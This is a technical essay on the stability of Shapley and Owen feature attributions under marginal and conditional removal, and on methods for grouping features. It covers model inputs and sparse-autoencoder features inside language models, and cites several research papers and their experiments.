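Because Shapley and Owen values are additive, the difference between the scores of $f$ and $g$ equals the score of the model $d = f - g$. A method is therefore unstable if a model can have outputs close to 0 on real data but large scores.

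### Conditional scores are always stable

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values are stable with $C = 1$. One way to see why is to add the features one at a time. At each step, the coalition's worth is the expected value of $d(X)$ given the features present so far. Each new feature revises this expectation, and the revisions are uncorrelated because the features already present cannot predict the error in a correct expectation. The mean squares of the revisions therefore add up to the variance of $d(X)$, which is at most $\|d\|^2$.

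A feature's score is the average of its revisions over all orders, and the mean square of an average can't exceed the average of the mean squares. It follows that

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i(d)^2\bigr] \le \|d\|^2.$$

The same argument applies to Owen values, which average over fewer orders. Conditional scores are therefore stable for both groups and individual features under any partition.

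Conditional scores depend only on a model's outputs on real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that a model that perfectly predicts the expected outcome has the same conditional scores as the outcome itself. In this precise sense, conditional scores are "true to the data".

However, the guarantee is for exact conditional scores, which are hard to compute, and approximations may not preserve it. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example of path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose scores depend on how the decision trees are arranged as well as on the function they compute, so two arrangements that compute the same function can get different scores.

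### Marginal scores can be unstable

Filom notes in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that marginal Shapley and Owen values depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. But they depend on the whole function, including its values on inputs that never occur.

Miroshnikov and colleagues measure this with a second distribution of inputs. Each input combines the features of a randomly chosen coalition from one row of data with the remaining features from another row. If two models have similar outputs on these mixed rows, their marginal scores are similar. The constant in this guarantee for a single Shapley value is 2 with two features and about 7 with ten.

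Models that agree on real rows need not agree on mixed rows that never occur in the data. For example, deleting the neuron described earlier that computes $\max(0, a-b)$ would change no output on a real prompt, but it would change the marginal scores of $a$ and $b$ to 0.

If every mixed row occurs in the data at some minimum relative rate, marginal scores are stable, but the constant $C$ increases with the dependence between features. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. The combination $(1, 0)$ makes up 25% of rows if we draw the features separately but only 5% of real rows, so an error on that combination counts five times as much as it would in the real data. The theorem then gives $C = 9$. If the features agree 99% of the time, the ratio is 50 and $C = 99$.

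The ratio can also be unbounded even when every mixed row is possible. Miroshnikov and colleagues give a condition under which no constant $C$ works, and normally distributed features meet it if they have any correlation. The more extreme $x_1$ is, the less likely a real row is to have $x_2$ near its mean, but mixed rows pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ as if they were independent. Two models can therefore disagree about rows with $x_1$ extreme and $x_2$ near its mean, with almost no effect on $\|f-g\|$.

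### Two nearly equal features

The paper's main example involves models that a lender might really end up with. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two noisy measurements of the same quantity, let $x_3$ be independent of both, and let all three have a mean of 0. Consider the models

$$f_a(x) = (1+a)x_1 + (1-a)x_2 + x_3,$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. Changing $a$ moves weight from $x_2$ to $x_1$, which hardly affects the output because the two are nearly equal.

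The table gives the scores for an input with $x_1 = 1.02$ and $x_2 = 0.98$. The underlying quantity has variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The score of $x_3$ is the same in every case.

| | a = 0 | a = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, leaving out x₃ | 2.00 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| Marginal score of x₁ | 1.02 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| Marginal score of x₂ | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| **Marginal score of the group {x₁, x₂}** | 2.00 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
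| Conditional score of x₁ | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| Conditional score of x₂ | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The marginal score of $x_1$ doubles, a change about 25 times as large as the output's. An applicant could learn from one model that $x_2$ mattered as much as $x_1$, and from the next that $x_2$ did not matter at all. The changes in the two scores almost cancel, so the group's score changes only as much as the output does.

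This problem can grow without limit as the features become more similar. In another of the paper's examples, the noise has standard deviation $\delta$ and the model is $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the typical output is about 0.45 and the typical size of the pair of scores is 4.5. With $\delta = 0.01$, the typical output falls to 0.14 and the typical size of the pair of scores rises to 14.

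### Why independent groups have stable scores

The sum in the last example is stable because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent of $x_3$. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any model if the groups are independent of each other. The features within a group can depend on each other in any way, and can even be identical.

The proof compares the marginal and conditional versions of the quotient game, in which whole groups are the players. Let $A$ be a set of groups, let $x_A$ be the values of all their features, and let $X_{\bar A}$ be the features of the other groups. Conditional removal gives

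$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_A, X_{\bar A}) \mid X_A = x_A\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_A, X_{\bar A})\bigr].$$

The two sides are equal because knowing $X_A$ does not change the distribution of $X_{\bar A}$. The right-hand side is the value under marginal removal, so every set of groups has the same worth in the conditional and marginal games, and each group's Shapley value is the same in both. Since the conditional values are stable with $C = 1$, so are the marginal ones.

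The sum of the Owen values in a group is stable too, because of the quotient game property. The same is true of Kamijo's two-step Shapley value, which also divides the group's score among its members.

The result extends to groups within groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if the groups at one level of a hierarchy are independent, the group scores at all higher levels are also stable, because combining independent groups produces larger independent groups.

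Real groups are seldom exactly independent, so there is also an approximate version. Let $r_A$ be how common a combination of values is when the groups in $A$ come from one row and the other groups from another, divided by how common it is in real data. If $r_A$ is bounded for every $A$, then the marginal and conditional scores of group $k$ satisfy

$$\|\phi_k^{\text{marg}} - \phi_k^{\text{cond}}\| \le C \, \max_A \, \sup |r_A - 1| \; \|f\|.$$

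If the groups are independent, every $r_A$ is 1 and the gap is zero. But the bound can fail even when groups are very weakly correlated, because it depends on the largest ratio, not the average. For example, if two groups are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.01, the ratio has no upper limit, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### Why adding up Shapley values is not enough

Adding up ordinary Shapley values for each group works if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. It can fail if the groups interact.

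Miroshnikov and colleagues use the model $f(x) = x_2x_3$, where every feature has a mean of 0 and $x_3$ is independent of the pair $x_1, x_2$. The marginal Shapley values of the pair add up to $\tfrac12 x_2x_3$, but the conditional ones add up to

$$\tfrac12 x_2x_3 - \tfrac16\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1]\,x_3.$$

The extra term appears because $x_1$ gives information about $x_2$. In the conditional game, $x_1$ and $x_3$ therefore receive credit for part of the product even when $x_2$ is absent. The quotient game does not include the coalition $\{x_1, x_3\}$, because that coalition splits the pair.

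Extending the example shows that the sums of marginal Shapley values are also unstable. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ always be equal, and let each of the three features be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The three models below then have the same output on every input that can occur. The scores are for the input $(1, 1, 1)$ under marginal removal, with groups $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$.

| Model | Shapley values of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Shapley total for {x₁, x₂} | Owen values of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Owen total for {x₁, x₂} |
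|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂x₃ | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| max(x₁, x₂) · x₃ | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) · x₃ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second and third models produce the same games as the earlier Texas examples, in which either copy of a feature was enough or the model needed both. The pair's Shapley total is twice as high in the third model as in the second, although no real input could distinguish the two models. The pair's Owen total is 1/2 in all three models.

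The Shapley value of $x_3$ also changes, from 1/3 to 2/3, even though $x_3$ is independent of the other features and every model uses it in the same way. Its Owen value does not change. Dependence inside other groups therefore does not affect the Owen value of a feature that is alone in its group, which is an advantage over Shapley values for individual features.

### Members of a group are not protected

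In the table, the Owen values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ change from 0 and 1/2 to 1/4 each. In the earlier example with nearly equal features, the model is a sum with no interactions, so Owen and Shapley values are identical, and the score of $x_1$ doubles with or without groups.

Miroshnikov and colleagues give an upper bound that shows what a member's score depends on. If the groups are independent, the size of a feature's Owen value is at most a constant times

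$$\|f\| + \sum_{T \subseteq B_k} \|f\|_{T},$$

where $B_k$ is the feature's own group and $\|f\|_T$ is the typical size of the output when the features in $T$ come from one row and all the others from another. The extra terms are about splitting the feature's own group. They reduce to $\|f\|$ if the members are independent of each other or if the group has only one member, and in those cases the score is stable.

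An upper bound can't show that scores are unstable in the remaining cases. The paper's general instability theorem for grouped values doesn't cover Owen values, because it assumes a rule that gives every coalition positive weight, and the Owen value gives zero weight to coalitions that contain parts of two groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues mention an extension to other rules, but a direct argument is enough here. Suppose the difference $d$ between two models depends only on two features in the same group. All the other features are then null players in the game for $d$, so the Owen values of the two features are their Shapley values in a game between them. Every example of instability with two features therefore applies to Owen values within a group.

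An analyst who wants stable scores for individual features therefore has two options. They can use conditional removal, which is difficult in practice, or report scores only for groups and for features that are independent of the rest.

The partition also has to put dependent features in the same group. If an analyst puts $x_1$ in one group and $x_2$ in another with $x_3$, changing $a$ from 0 to 1 raises the first group's score from 1.02 to 2.04 and lowers the second's by 0.98. An analyst who groups features by meaning could easily make this mistake, since two features with different labels may still carry the same information. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead group features by a measure of statistical dependence.

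Unstable scores can still be correct, because the models with $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ do use their inputs differently. A group score is stable partly because it leaves out this difference.

### Experiments with trained models

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested the theory on models they trained to predict $3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise. A third feature, $x_1$, closely matched $x_2$, but the true function did not use it. They measured each score's size by its root mean square over 1,000 inputs.

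They first trained two models on the same 25,000 examples, using two versions of gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. Each model's typical output was about 1.38, and their outputs differed by only 0.09. But the marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ was 0.03 in one model and 0.19 in the other. Over the three features, the explanations were 0.265 apart, about three times as far as the outputs. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ grouped together and $x_3$ on its own, the distance between the group scores was 0.071, which is within the theoretical limit of 0.09.

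In a second experiment, they trained five models on data with different amounts of noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$. They then compared each model with the true function on a mixture of the five datasets.

| Noise level in training data | Distance between outputs | Distance between Shapley values | Distance between group scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.960 | 0.052 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.475 | 0.042 |
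| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.406 | 0.039 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.315 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.104 | 0.037 |

All five models were about equally accurate. The model trained without noise relied entirely on $x_1$, which the true function ignores, and the error in its Shapley values was about 14 times the error in its outputs. The group scores had smaller errors than the outputs in every case. These results match the theory closely, but the experimenters had built the data so that the two groups were independent.

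They also used two public datasets whose groups were not designed to be independent, this time computing Owen values for the individual features. The first dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers and has 20 features for predicting who will default. They trained a reference model and 20 others with similar predictions, and recorded the largest distance from the reference model under four partitions. The largest distance between outputs was 0.267.

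| Number of groups | Largest distance between Owen values | Largest distance between group scores |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.388 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| 9 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

The second dataset is for predicting the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from 81 of its features, many of them strongly dependent. The largest distance between the outputs of 25 models and those of the reference model was 2.8. For the Owen values of individual features, the largest distance was between 11.1 and 11.3 under all six partitions. For the group scores, the largest distance fell from 7.2 under the finest partition to 2.5 under the coarsest.

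As the theory predicts, the individual Owen values hardly became more stable as the groups changed. The group scores did improve, but larger groups can cause this whether or not they capture the dependence between features. In the extreme case where all the features form one group, that group's score is the output minus its average, so the distance between group scores can't exceed the distance between outputs. Larger groups move towards this trivial case. The paper does not include a comparison with random groups of the same sizes, which would have shown how much the choice of groups mattered. On the credit data, using ten groups was hardly better than using none.

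In an earlier version of the work, Miroshnikov and colleagues applied Kamijo's two-step Shapley values to the credit data and compared two kinds of model. The pattern was similar, and the group scores differed between the two kinds by about as much as the outputs did only when there were as few as six groups.

Grouping also changed which features looked important. The credit data include the customer's last six monthly bills, which are strongly dependent. Each bill had a lower Owen value than the customer's credit limit, but the six bills as a group scored higher than the limit. Dependence has this effect in general. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if $n$ features are close copies of one quantity, each gets about $1/n$ of the credit under conditional removal, so adding copies can lower an important quantity's rank.

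The individual Owen and Shapley values were very similar on the credit data. Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest this is because the dependence was moderate and the model was close to a sum of functions of single features. The model was a sum of shallow trees, each using at most five features.

### Internal features of one layer

These theorems are stated for model inputs, but their proofs require only that the features have a joint distribution and that the model is a function of them. The SAE features of a single layer can satisfy both conditions, because the choice of prompts determines their distribution and the rest of the network computes the output from their values. Marginal removal then corresponds to resample ablation in which all the replacement values come from one prompt.

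Here, $f$ and $g$ are two versions of the later layers. For example, a developer might fine-tune those layers and leave everything up to the chosen layer unchanged. If the network's outputs barely change, the conditional scores of its features must barely change too, and so must the marginal scores of any independent groups.

The theory does not cover retraining the network from a different random initialization or training a new SAE on the same network, because either would produce different features, leaving no common list of players. It also does not cover fine-tuning the earlier layers, because that changes both the distribution of the features and the function that uses them.

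The theory also fits poorly when the players come from several layers. If ablating one feature changes later ones, we can't set each player's value separately, as the marginal game requires. Freezing the later features solves that problem, but a later group still can't be independent of the earlier groups that determine it.

Even within one layer, the SAE's reconstruction error affects the output and carries information about the prompt, but it is not part of any player. To apply the theorem, the researcher would have to make the error a player, and the error would have to be independent of the features outside its group.

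### Can groups that share a prompt be independent?

Groups can be independent even though they all get their values from the same prompt. Suppose a researcher writes prompts that pair each of 50 American states with each of ten relations, such as "capital of" and "largest city in", and uses every pair equally often. A group of features that responds only to the state is then independent of one that responds only to the relation, because knowing the state gives no information about the relation.

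In ordinary text, some relations occur much more often with some states than with others, so independence depends on the prompts as well as the features. A partition might give stable scores on a balanced set of test questions but unstable scores on text from the internet.

Even on balanced prompts, the activation of a Texas feature may vary slightly with the wording of the question. If we then combine the state features from one prompt with the relation features from another, the result may be close to a natural set of activations, but no prompt produces exactly that set. The ratio $r_A$ compares how often a combination occurs in mixed and real data, so it doesn't exist for combinations that never occur in real data. The approximate theorem then gives no bound, however small the variation is.

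Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the general version of this problem. If real data occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible values, and that part is not made up of pieces that can be combined freely, then mixing values from different rows produces inputs outside it. A language model's activations are an extreme case, because a finite set of prompts gives only a finite set of points.

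This doesn't mean that group scores must be unstable in practice. A network may respond in much the same way to a mixed set of activations and to a natural one nearby. Turning this into a guarantee would require an additional assumption about how quickly the difference between the two networks can change. Suppose $d = f - g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between activations. For any set of groups $A$ that we keep, the marginal and conditional worths then differ by at most

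$$L \cdot W_1\bigl(P(X_{\bar A} \mid X_A = x_A),\; P(X_{\bar A})\bigr).$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance we have to move values to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is small when knowing the kept groups' activations only slightly changes the distribution of the removed groups' activations. But it may be large if the kept activations identify the prompt.

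### Setting removed groups to zero

Many researchers remove SAE features by setting them to zero instead of resampling them. Miroshnikov and colleagues' theory does not cover fixed baselines like this, and independent groups are not enough to extend it. The baseline might be a combination of feature values that real prompts never produce, and two networks that match on every real prompt could then give different outputs for it.

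Zero is a more promising baseline for sparse features. Suppose that, whatever values the kept groups take, there is a probability of at least $p$ that all the removed groups are off anyway. Real prompts then already test the networks on the ablated activations, at least a fraction $p$ of the time. For each set of kept groups, the typical difference between the two networks after the ablation is therefore at most

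$$\frac{\|f-g\|}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

If ten groups are independent and each is off on 90% of prompts, $p$ is at least $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The ablated networks then differ by at most 1.7 times as much as the original ones.

The condition is realistic only for features that are roughly on or off. If the exact activation values in the kept groups identify the prompt, they also determine whether the removed groups are on, and $p$ falls to zero.

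Stability also fails if one feature implies another in a different group. Suppose every prompt that activates the Dallas feature also activates the Texas feature. Then no real prompt has Dallas on and Texas off, so two networks with the same outputs on every prompt could have different outputs when Texas is ablated and Dallas is left on. Putting both features in one group avoids this problem for the group's score, but not for the Owen values of the two features.

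## Who decides the groups, and how much does the choice matter?

The Owen value requires a partition, but its formula doesn't determine which one to use. In the earlier example, a model outputs "Austin" if its "capital of" feature $c$ and at least one of two Texas features, $a$ and $b$, are present. There are five ways to divide these three features into groups.

| Partition | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
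| {a, b} and {c} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {a} and {b, c} | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| {b} and {a, c} | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| All separate, or all together | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The model is the same in every row. In the second row, $a$ gets no credit because the group $\{b,c\}$ can produce the answer alone. If $a$ is added before that group, $c$ is still missing, and if $a$ is added after it, the answer is already complete.

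More copies make the problem worse. Suppose the Texas feature splits into ten copies, and an analyst groups nine of them together but mistakenly puts the tenth with $c$. The tenth copy then gets 1/4, $c$ gets 3/4, and the other nine copies get 0.

Most methods for choosing groups come from work on model inputs, and they follow different principles.

### Grouping features that carry the same information

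Marginal group scores are stable if the groups are independent, so Miroshnikov and colleagues group inputs by statistical dependence. They measure the dependence between two features with the maximal information coefficient (MIC). To compute it, we draw a grid over a scatter plot of the two features and calculate the mutual information $I$ between the column and the row of a random point. This is how much we learn about one from knowing the other. The coefficient is the highest value over all grids $G$ of

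$$\frac{I(X,Y)|_G}{\log \|G\|},$$

where $\|G\|$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. It is 0 if the features are independent and at most 1.

The clustering starts with every feature in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average value of $1 - \text{MIC}$ between their members, until that value exceeds a threshold the analyst sets.

Miroshnikov and colleagues use an example with seven variables to show why correlation is not enough for choosing groups. The first, $x_0$, is uniform between $-4\pi$ and $4\pi$, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are noisy versions of $x_0^2$, $\sin x_0$ and $x_0/2$. The variable $x_4$ is independent of the rest, and $x_5$ and $x_6$ are the coordinates of a noisy point on a circle. MIC clustering with a threshold of 0.7 recovers the three true groups. Clustering by correlation with the same threshold joins only $x_0$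 and $x_3$ and leaves the other five variables on their own, because correlation measures straight-line relationships and misses the parabola and the circle.

However, MIC compares only two features at a time. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, and let $x_3$ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Every pair is independent, so the clustering puts each feature in its own group, even though any two determine the third. The stability theorem would not apply to these groups, because it requires each group to be independent of all the others taken together.

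### Grouping features that work together

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, instead group features that interact in the model. Two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if

$$v(A \cup B) - v(B) \neq v(A),$$

so that the effect of adding $A$ depends on whether $B$ is present. The algorithm takes the first feature and tests it against all the others at once. If it detects an interaction, it splits the others in half and tests each half, and continues until it has found the individual features responsible. These join the first feature's group, and the enlarged group goes through the same test. Once nothing more joins, the algorithm starts a new group with the next feature. The number of tests grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ features.

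If the groups are correct, their scores are easy to compute. No group interacts with another, so each adds the same amount to every coalition, and its Shapley value in the quotient game is its worth alone. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair $\{x_2,x_3\}$. The pair's score equals the drop in the model's output when either member is set to 0.

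The test can miss interactions, as it does in the Texas example if we compare only the case where all features are present with the case where all are removed. If $a$ is first in the list, the algorithm tests it against $b$ and $c$ together and finds $v(abc) - v(bc) - v(a) = 1 - 1 - 0 = 0$. It therefore leaves $a$ alone and groups $b$ with $c$, the partition that gives $a$ no credit. If $c$ is first, all three features end up in one group. Sivill and Flach draw the inputs for each test at random, so a different draw may reveal the missed interaction.

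By Sivill and Flach's definition, the single group is correct, because the model is not a sum of separate parts. But a score of 1 for everything explains nothing, a problem they acknowledge for models that multiply all their inputs. This problem would be common inside a transformer, where LayerNorm rescales the whole residual stream and so makes most features interact at least slightly. The groups would then depend on how small an interaction has to be before we ignore it. Sivill and Flach found that their groups varied widely with this threshold under conditional removal.

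Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, start from cases where a group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores. They call this an attribution conflict. In the Texas example, the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1/3, but the pair gets 1/2 as a single player. Zheng and colleagues show that such conflicts come from interactions that include only some members of a group. They propose judging a group $S$ by the share of its interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group:

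$$Q(S) = \frac{\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}{\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\,|I(T)|}.$$

Here $I(T)$ is the strength of the interaction among the features in $T$. The interaction can be an AND, which needs all of them, or an OR, which needs at least one.

Zheng and colleagues trained networks to imitate 20 functions with known interactions. The average $Q$ was 0.95 for groups that the interactions never split and 0.01 for groups that they always split. In a sentiment classifier, $Q$ was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which splits the film title *Blair Witch*.

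A group's $Q$ depends on how we write the game as a sum of interactions, and there can be more than one way. The Texas game is equal to both of these sums:

$$[a \text{ AND } c] + [b \text{ AND } c] - [a \text{ AND } b \text{ AND } c],$$
$$[c] + [a \text{ OR } b] - [a \text{ OR } b \text{ OR } c].$$

| Group | Q with AND interactions | Q with OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.40 | 1.00 |
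| {b, c} | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Zheng and colleagues choose the sum with the smallest total strength, but both sums have the minimum total of 3. The first supports grouping $b$ with $c$, and the second supports grouping $a$ with $b$.

The grouping is ambiguous because features can belong together as substitutes or as partners. Features $a$ and $b$ are substitutes because either can replace the other, while $b$ and $c$ are partners because they work together to produce the answer. Dependence clustering tends to group substitutes because they carry the same information. Interaction-based methods may group substitutes, partners or both. An analyst who wants to know how much the model relied on Texas needs $a$ and $b$ in one group and $c$ in another.

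### Groups from image structure

For images, researchers often arrange the groups in a hierarchy of regions. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, require the hierarchy to have what they call the T-property, which means that if the model recognizes a category in one region, it must also recognize it in any larger region containing that one. A plain grid can break this rule, for example if the model recognizes a dog's face in one cell but not in the larger cell that contains it, where the background is cluttered.

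O-Shap starts with regions bounded by detected edges, then merges neighbouring regions that score similarly when the model is given each one alone. Zhou and colleagues prove that this guarantees the T-property, but their proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. A neural network need not satisfy this assumption, since two halves of a face could each score low while the whole face scores high. In tests on an image classifier, O-Shap's scores overlapped better with object outlines than plain SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28), but plain SHAP matched bounding boxes better (0.61 against 0.47).

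ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, builds its hierarchy from the image alone, so the groups stay the same if the model changes. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions for which

$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

is smallest after merging. Rashid and colleagues compared this hierarchy with SHAP's grid, using the same recursive calculation for both, so the partition was the main difference. Over seven experiments, ShapBPT matched known object outlines better on average. It also did better in tests that add or remove the highest-scoring pixels first.

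One of the seven experiments used an artificial model whose output is the proportion of an object's pixels that are present. That model is additive, so its exact Owen values are the same for every partition. The calculation stops early and spreads credit equally over each undivided block, so any advantage ShapBPT has there must come from reaching the object's outline in fewer evaluations. At least some of its advantage therefore comes from approximating the values better, not from choosing better values to compute.

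Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 people to each rank four kinds of explanation for four images. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings and SHAP's grid in 6%. But people may prefer an explanation that follows a familiar outline, whether or not the model uses that outline.

### Groups from domain knowledge

In finance, experts often know which features describe the same thing. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) turn this knowledge into rules about which features must share a group. Under one rule, features must share a group if someone could reasonably have recorded the same information differently. For example, one lender may count payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late, while another may count all late payments and those more than three months late.

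In their example, a customer has only long-overdue payments, and a third feature is enough on its own for the model to predict default. With the first way of recording payments, the Shapley values of the two payment counts add up to 1/2. With the second, they add up to 2/3, because both counts now signal default instead of only one. The group's score in the quotient game is 1/2 both times. Re-encoding the features within a group never changes the group's score if no information is lost, because the quotient game always includes or removes the group as a whole.

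A second rule is that a group's score should rise when the customer's situation gets worse. When one payment by a customer in a public credit dataset was changed from 30 days late to 60 days late, the total Shapley value of the late-payment features fell, although the customer had become a greater risk. The total Owen value did not fall.

The result about re-encoding also applies to an SAE, because setting a feature to zero subtracts its vector $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation. A group's score therefore depends only on the sum of its members' vectors, not on how the SAE divides that sum into features. A larger dictionary could split every feature in a group without changing the group's score, as long as no part of the sum moves to another group.

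### Groups inside a network

The simplest way to group a network's parts is by architecture, for example by putting all the attention heads in a layer together. This requires no judgement, so everyone gets the same partition. But parts with the same role can be in different places. The name mover heads of GPT-2 Small are in layers 9 and 10, so grouping by layer would separate heads that can substitute for each other.

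One way to group SAE features is by the similarity of their decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, since features that add similar vectors to the activation should affect later layers similarly. This ignores when the features are active. Grouping by joint activation takes that into account but ignores how the features affect later layers. If most of the prompts are about state capitals, the Texas and "capital of" features will often be active together and may end up in one group. Two features that cover neighbouring parts of a continuous concept may rarely be active together and so end up in different groups.

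Most groups in published work are supernodes. An attribution graph shows which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt, and a researcher makes supernodes by grouping the features in it whose labels have similar meanings. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* automates this for 5 to 60 cents per graph. A language model groups the most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then merges or removes groups in a final pass.

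The same study compares these groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model reads a description of a group and must pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In the other, the model must pick the five passages out of ten that activate a member of the group.

| Groups made by | Correct feature | Correct passages | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
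| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups are thus about as easy to interpret as the human ones. But Owen values depend on which features are grouped together, and neither test measures whether the pipeline and a person group them the same way. The Rand index is a simple measure of this agreement. It is the proportion of feature pairs that two partitions either both put together or both keep apart. The partitions $\{a,b\},\{c\}$ and $\{a\},\{b,c\}$ have a Rand index of 1/3, because they agree on only one of the three pairs, $a$ and $c$, which both keep apart.

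Supernodes also need some adjustment before they fit the Owen formula. They leave many features ungrouped, since the full pipeline grouped about 208 features per graph and graphs of this kind have around 585. A partition has to include every player, so an analyst must put each remaining feature in its own group, collect them all in one large group, or keep them active throughout. Each choice changes the game or the partition. The pipeline's instructions also allow groups to depend on the prompt. On a question about Dallas, it may merge several southern states into one group but keep Texas separate, so scores for "southern states" on two prompts may refer to different sets of features.

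In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by what they do on a set of prompts rather than by their labels. They measure how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. For each pair of neurons, they calculate one cosine similarity for the input contributions and another for the output contributions, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. They then use spectral clustering, a standard method, to divide the neurons into as many groups as the analyst requests.

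On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues obtained groups of neurons for steps such as "Texas" and "say Austin". They measured the separation between groups using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when items are about as close to another group as to their own. The score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. One alternative method reached 0.27 with 64 groups, but its groups were much less even in size, and 5.2% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects on the output. The low scores suggest these neurons do not fall into clearly separate groups, so reasonable analysts could draw the boundaries differently.

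A third method, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Its developers compared the results only with random groups, because the field has no standard clustering method. They adjusted the grouping rules on pilot examples and did not measure how sensitive the groups are to those rules.

### When features split or absorb each other

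Feature splitting doesn't harm group scores if all the pieces go into the same group. But splitting produces narrower features, which get narrower labels. If one piece of a Texas feature is most active in passages about state capitals, a person or a language model may group it with "capital of". This produces the partition $\{a\},\{b,c\}$, in which the other piece, $a$, gets no credit.

An SAE can also fail to activate a general feature because a more specific feature's direction already includes it, a problem known as feature absorption. Suppose that Dallas always implies Texas, and that a prompt about Dallas produces the activation $\mathbf{d}_T + \mathbf{d}_D$, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with separate features for Texas and Dallas must activate each at 1, for a total of 2. If the Dallas feature instead points along $(\mathbf{d}_T + \mathbf{d}_D)/\sqrt{2}$,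 it can reproduce the same vector alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the second solution, in which the Texas feature stays off on prompts about Dallas.

Under zero ablation, a feature that is off is a null player and gets 0 in any partition. If the answer needs only the Dallas and "capital of" features, each gets 1/2, and the Texas feature, which is off, gets 0 even though the model used the information that Dallas is in Texas. On a prompt about a Texan city that has no feature of its own, the Texas feature could get 1/2 for the same reasoning step. A reader can't infer this difference from the Texas feature's label, because the passages on which the feature is most active are all about Texas.

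Putting both features in one group gives the group a score of 1/2 on both prompts. However, the Dallas feature now represents both the city and the state, and in a partition it can belong to only one group. An analyst who wants separate scores for cities and states would have to change the dictionary.

### How much regrouping can change SAE scores

Regrouping matters only if three or more features interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much of the joint effect of SAE features comes from interactions. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, and measured the model's behavior. They tried to predict the results for new subsets, first by adding up the features' individual effects and then by including pairwise interactions.

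Single effects did not fully explain the variation in any of the 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but they explained most of it in many of them. Across 18 main combinations, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.978 with single effects and 0.996 with pairs. In these cases, regrouping the features would probably change their scores little.

Ma and colleagues got different results when they added combinations of 16 features to steer a model on 1,400 exam questions. The features' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced that to 39%. Some of that 39% is error in fitting the predictions, but the rest comes from interactions among three or more features. How credit for those interactions is divided can depend on how the features are grouped.

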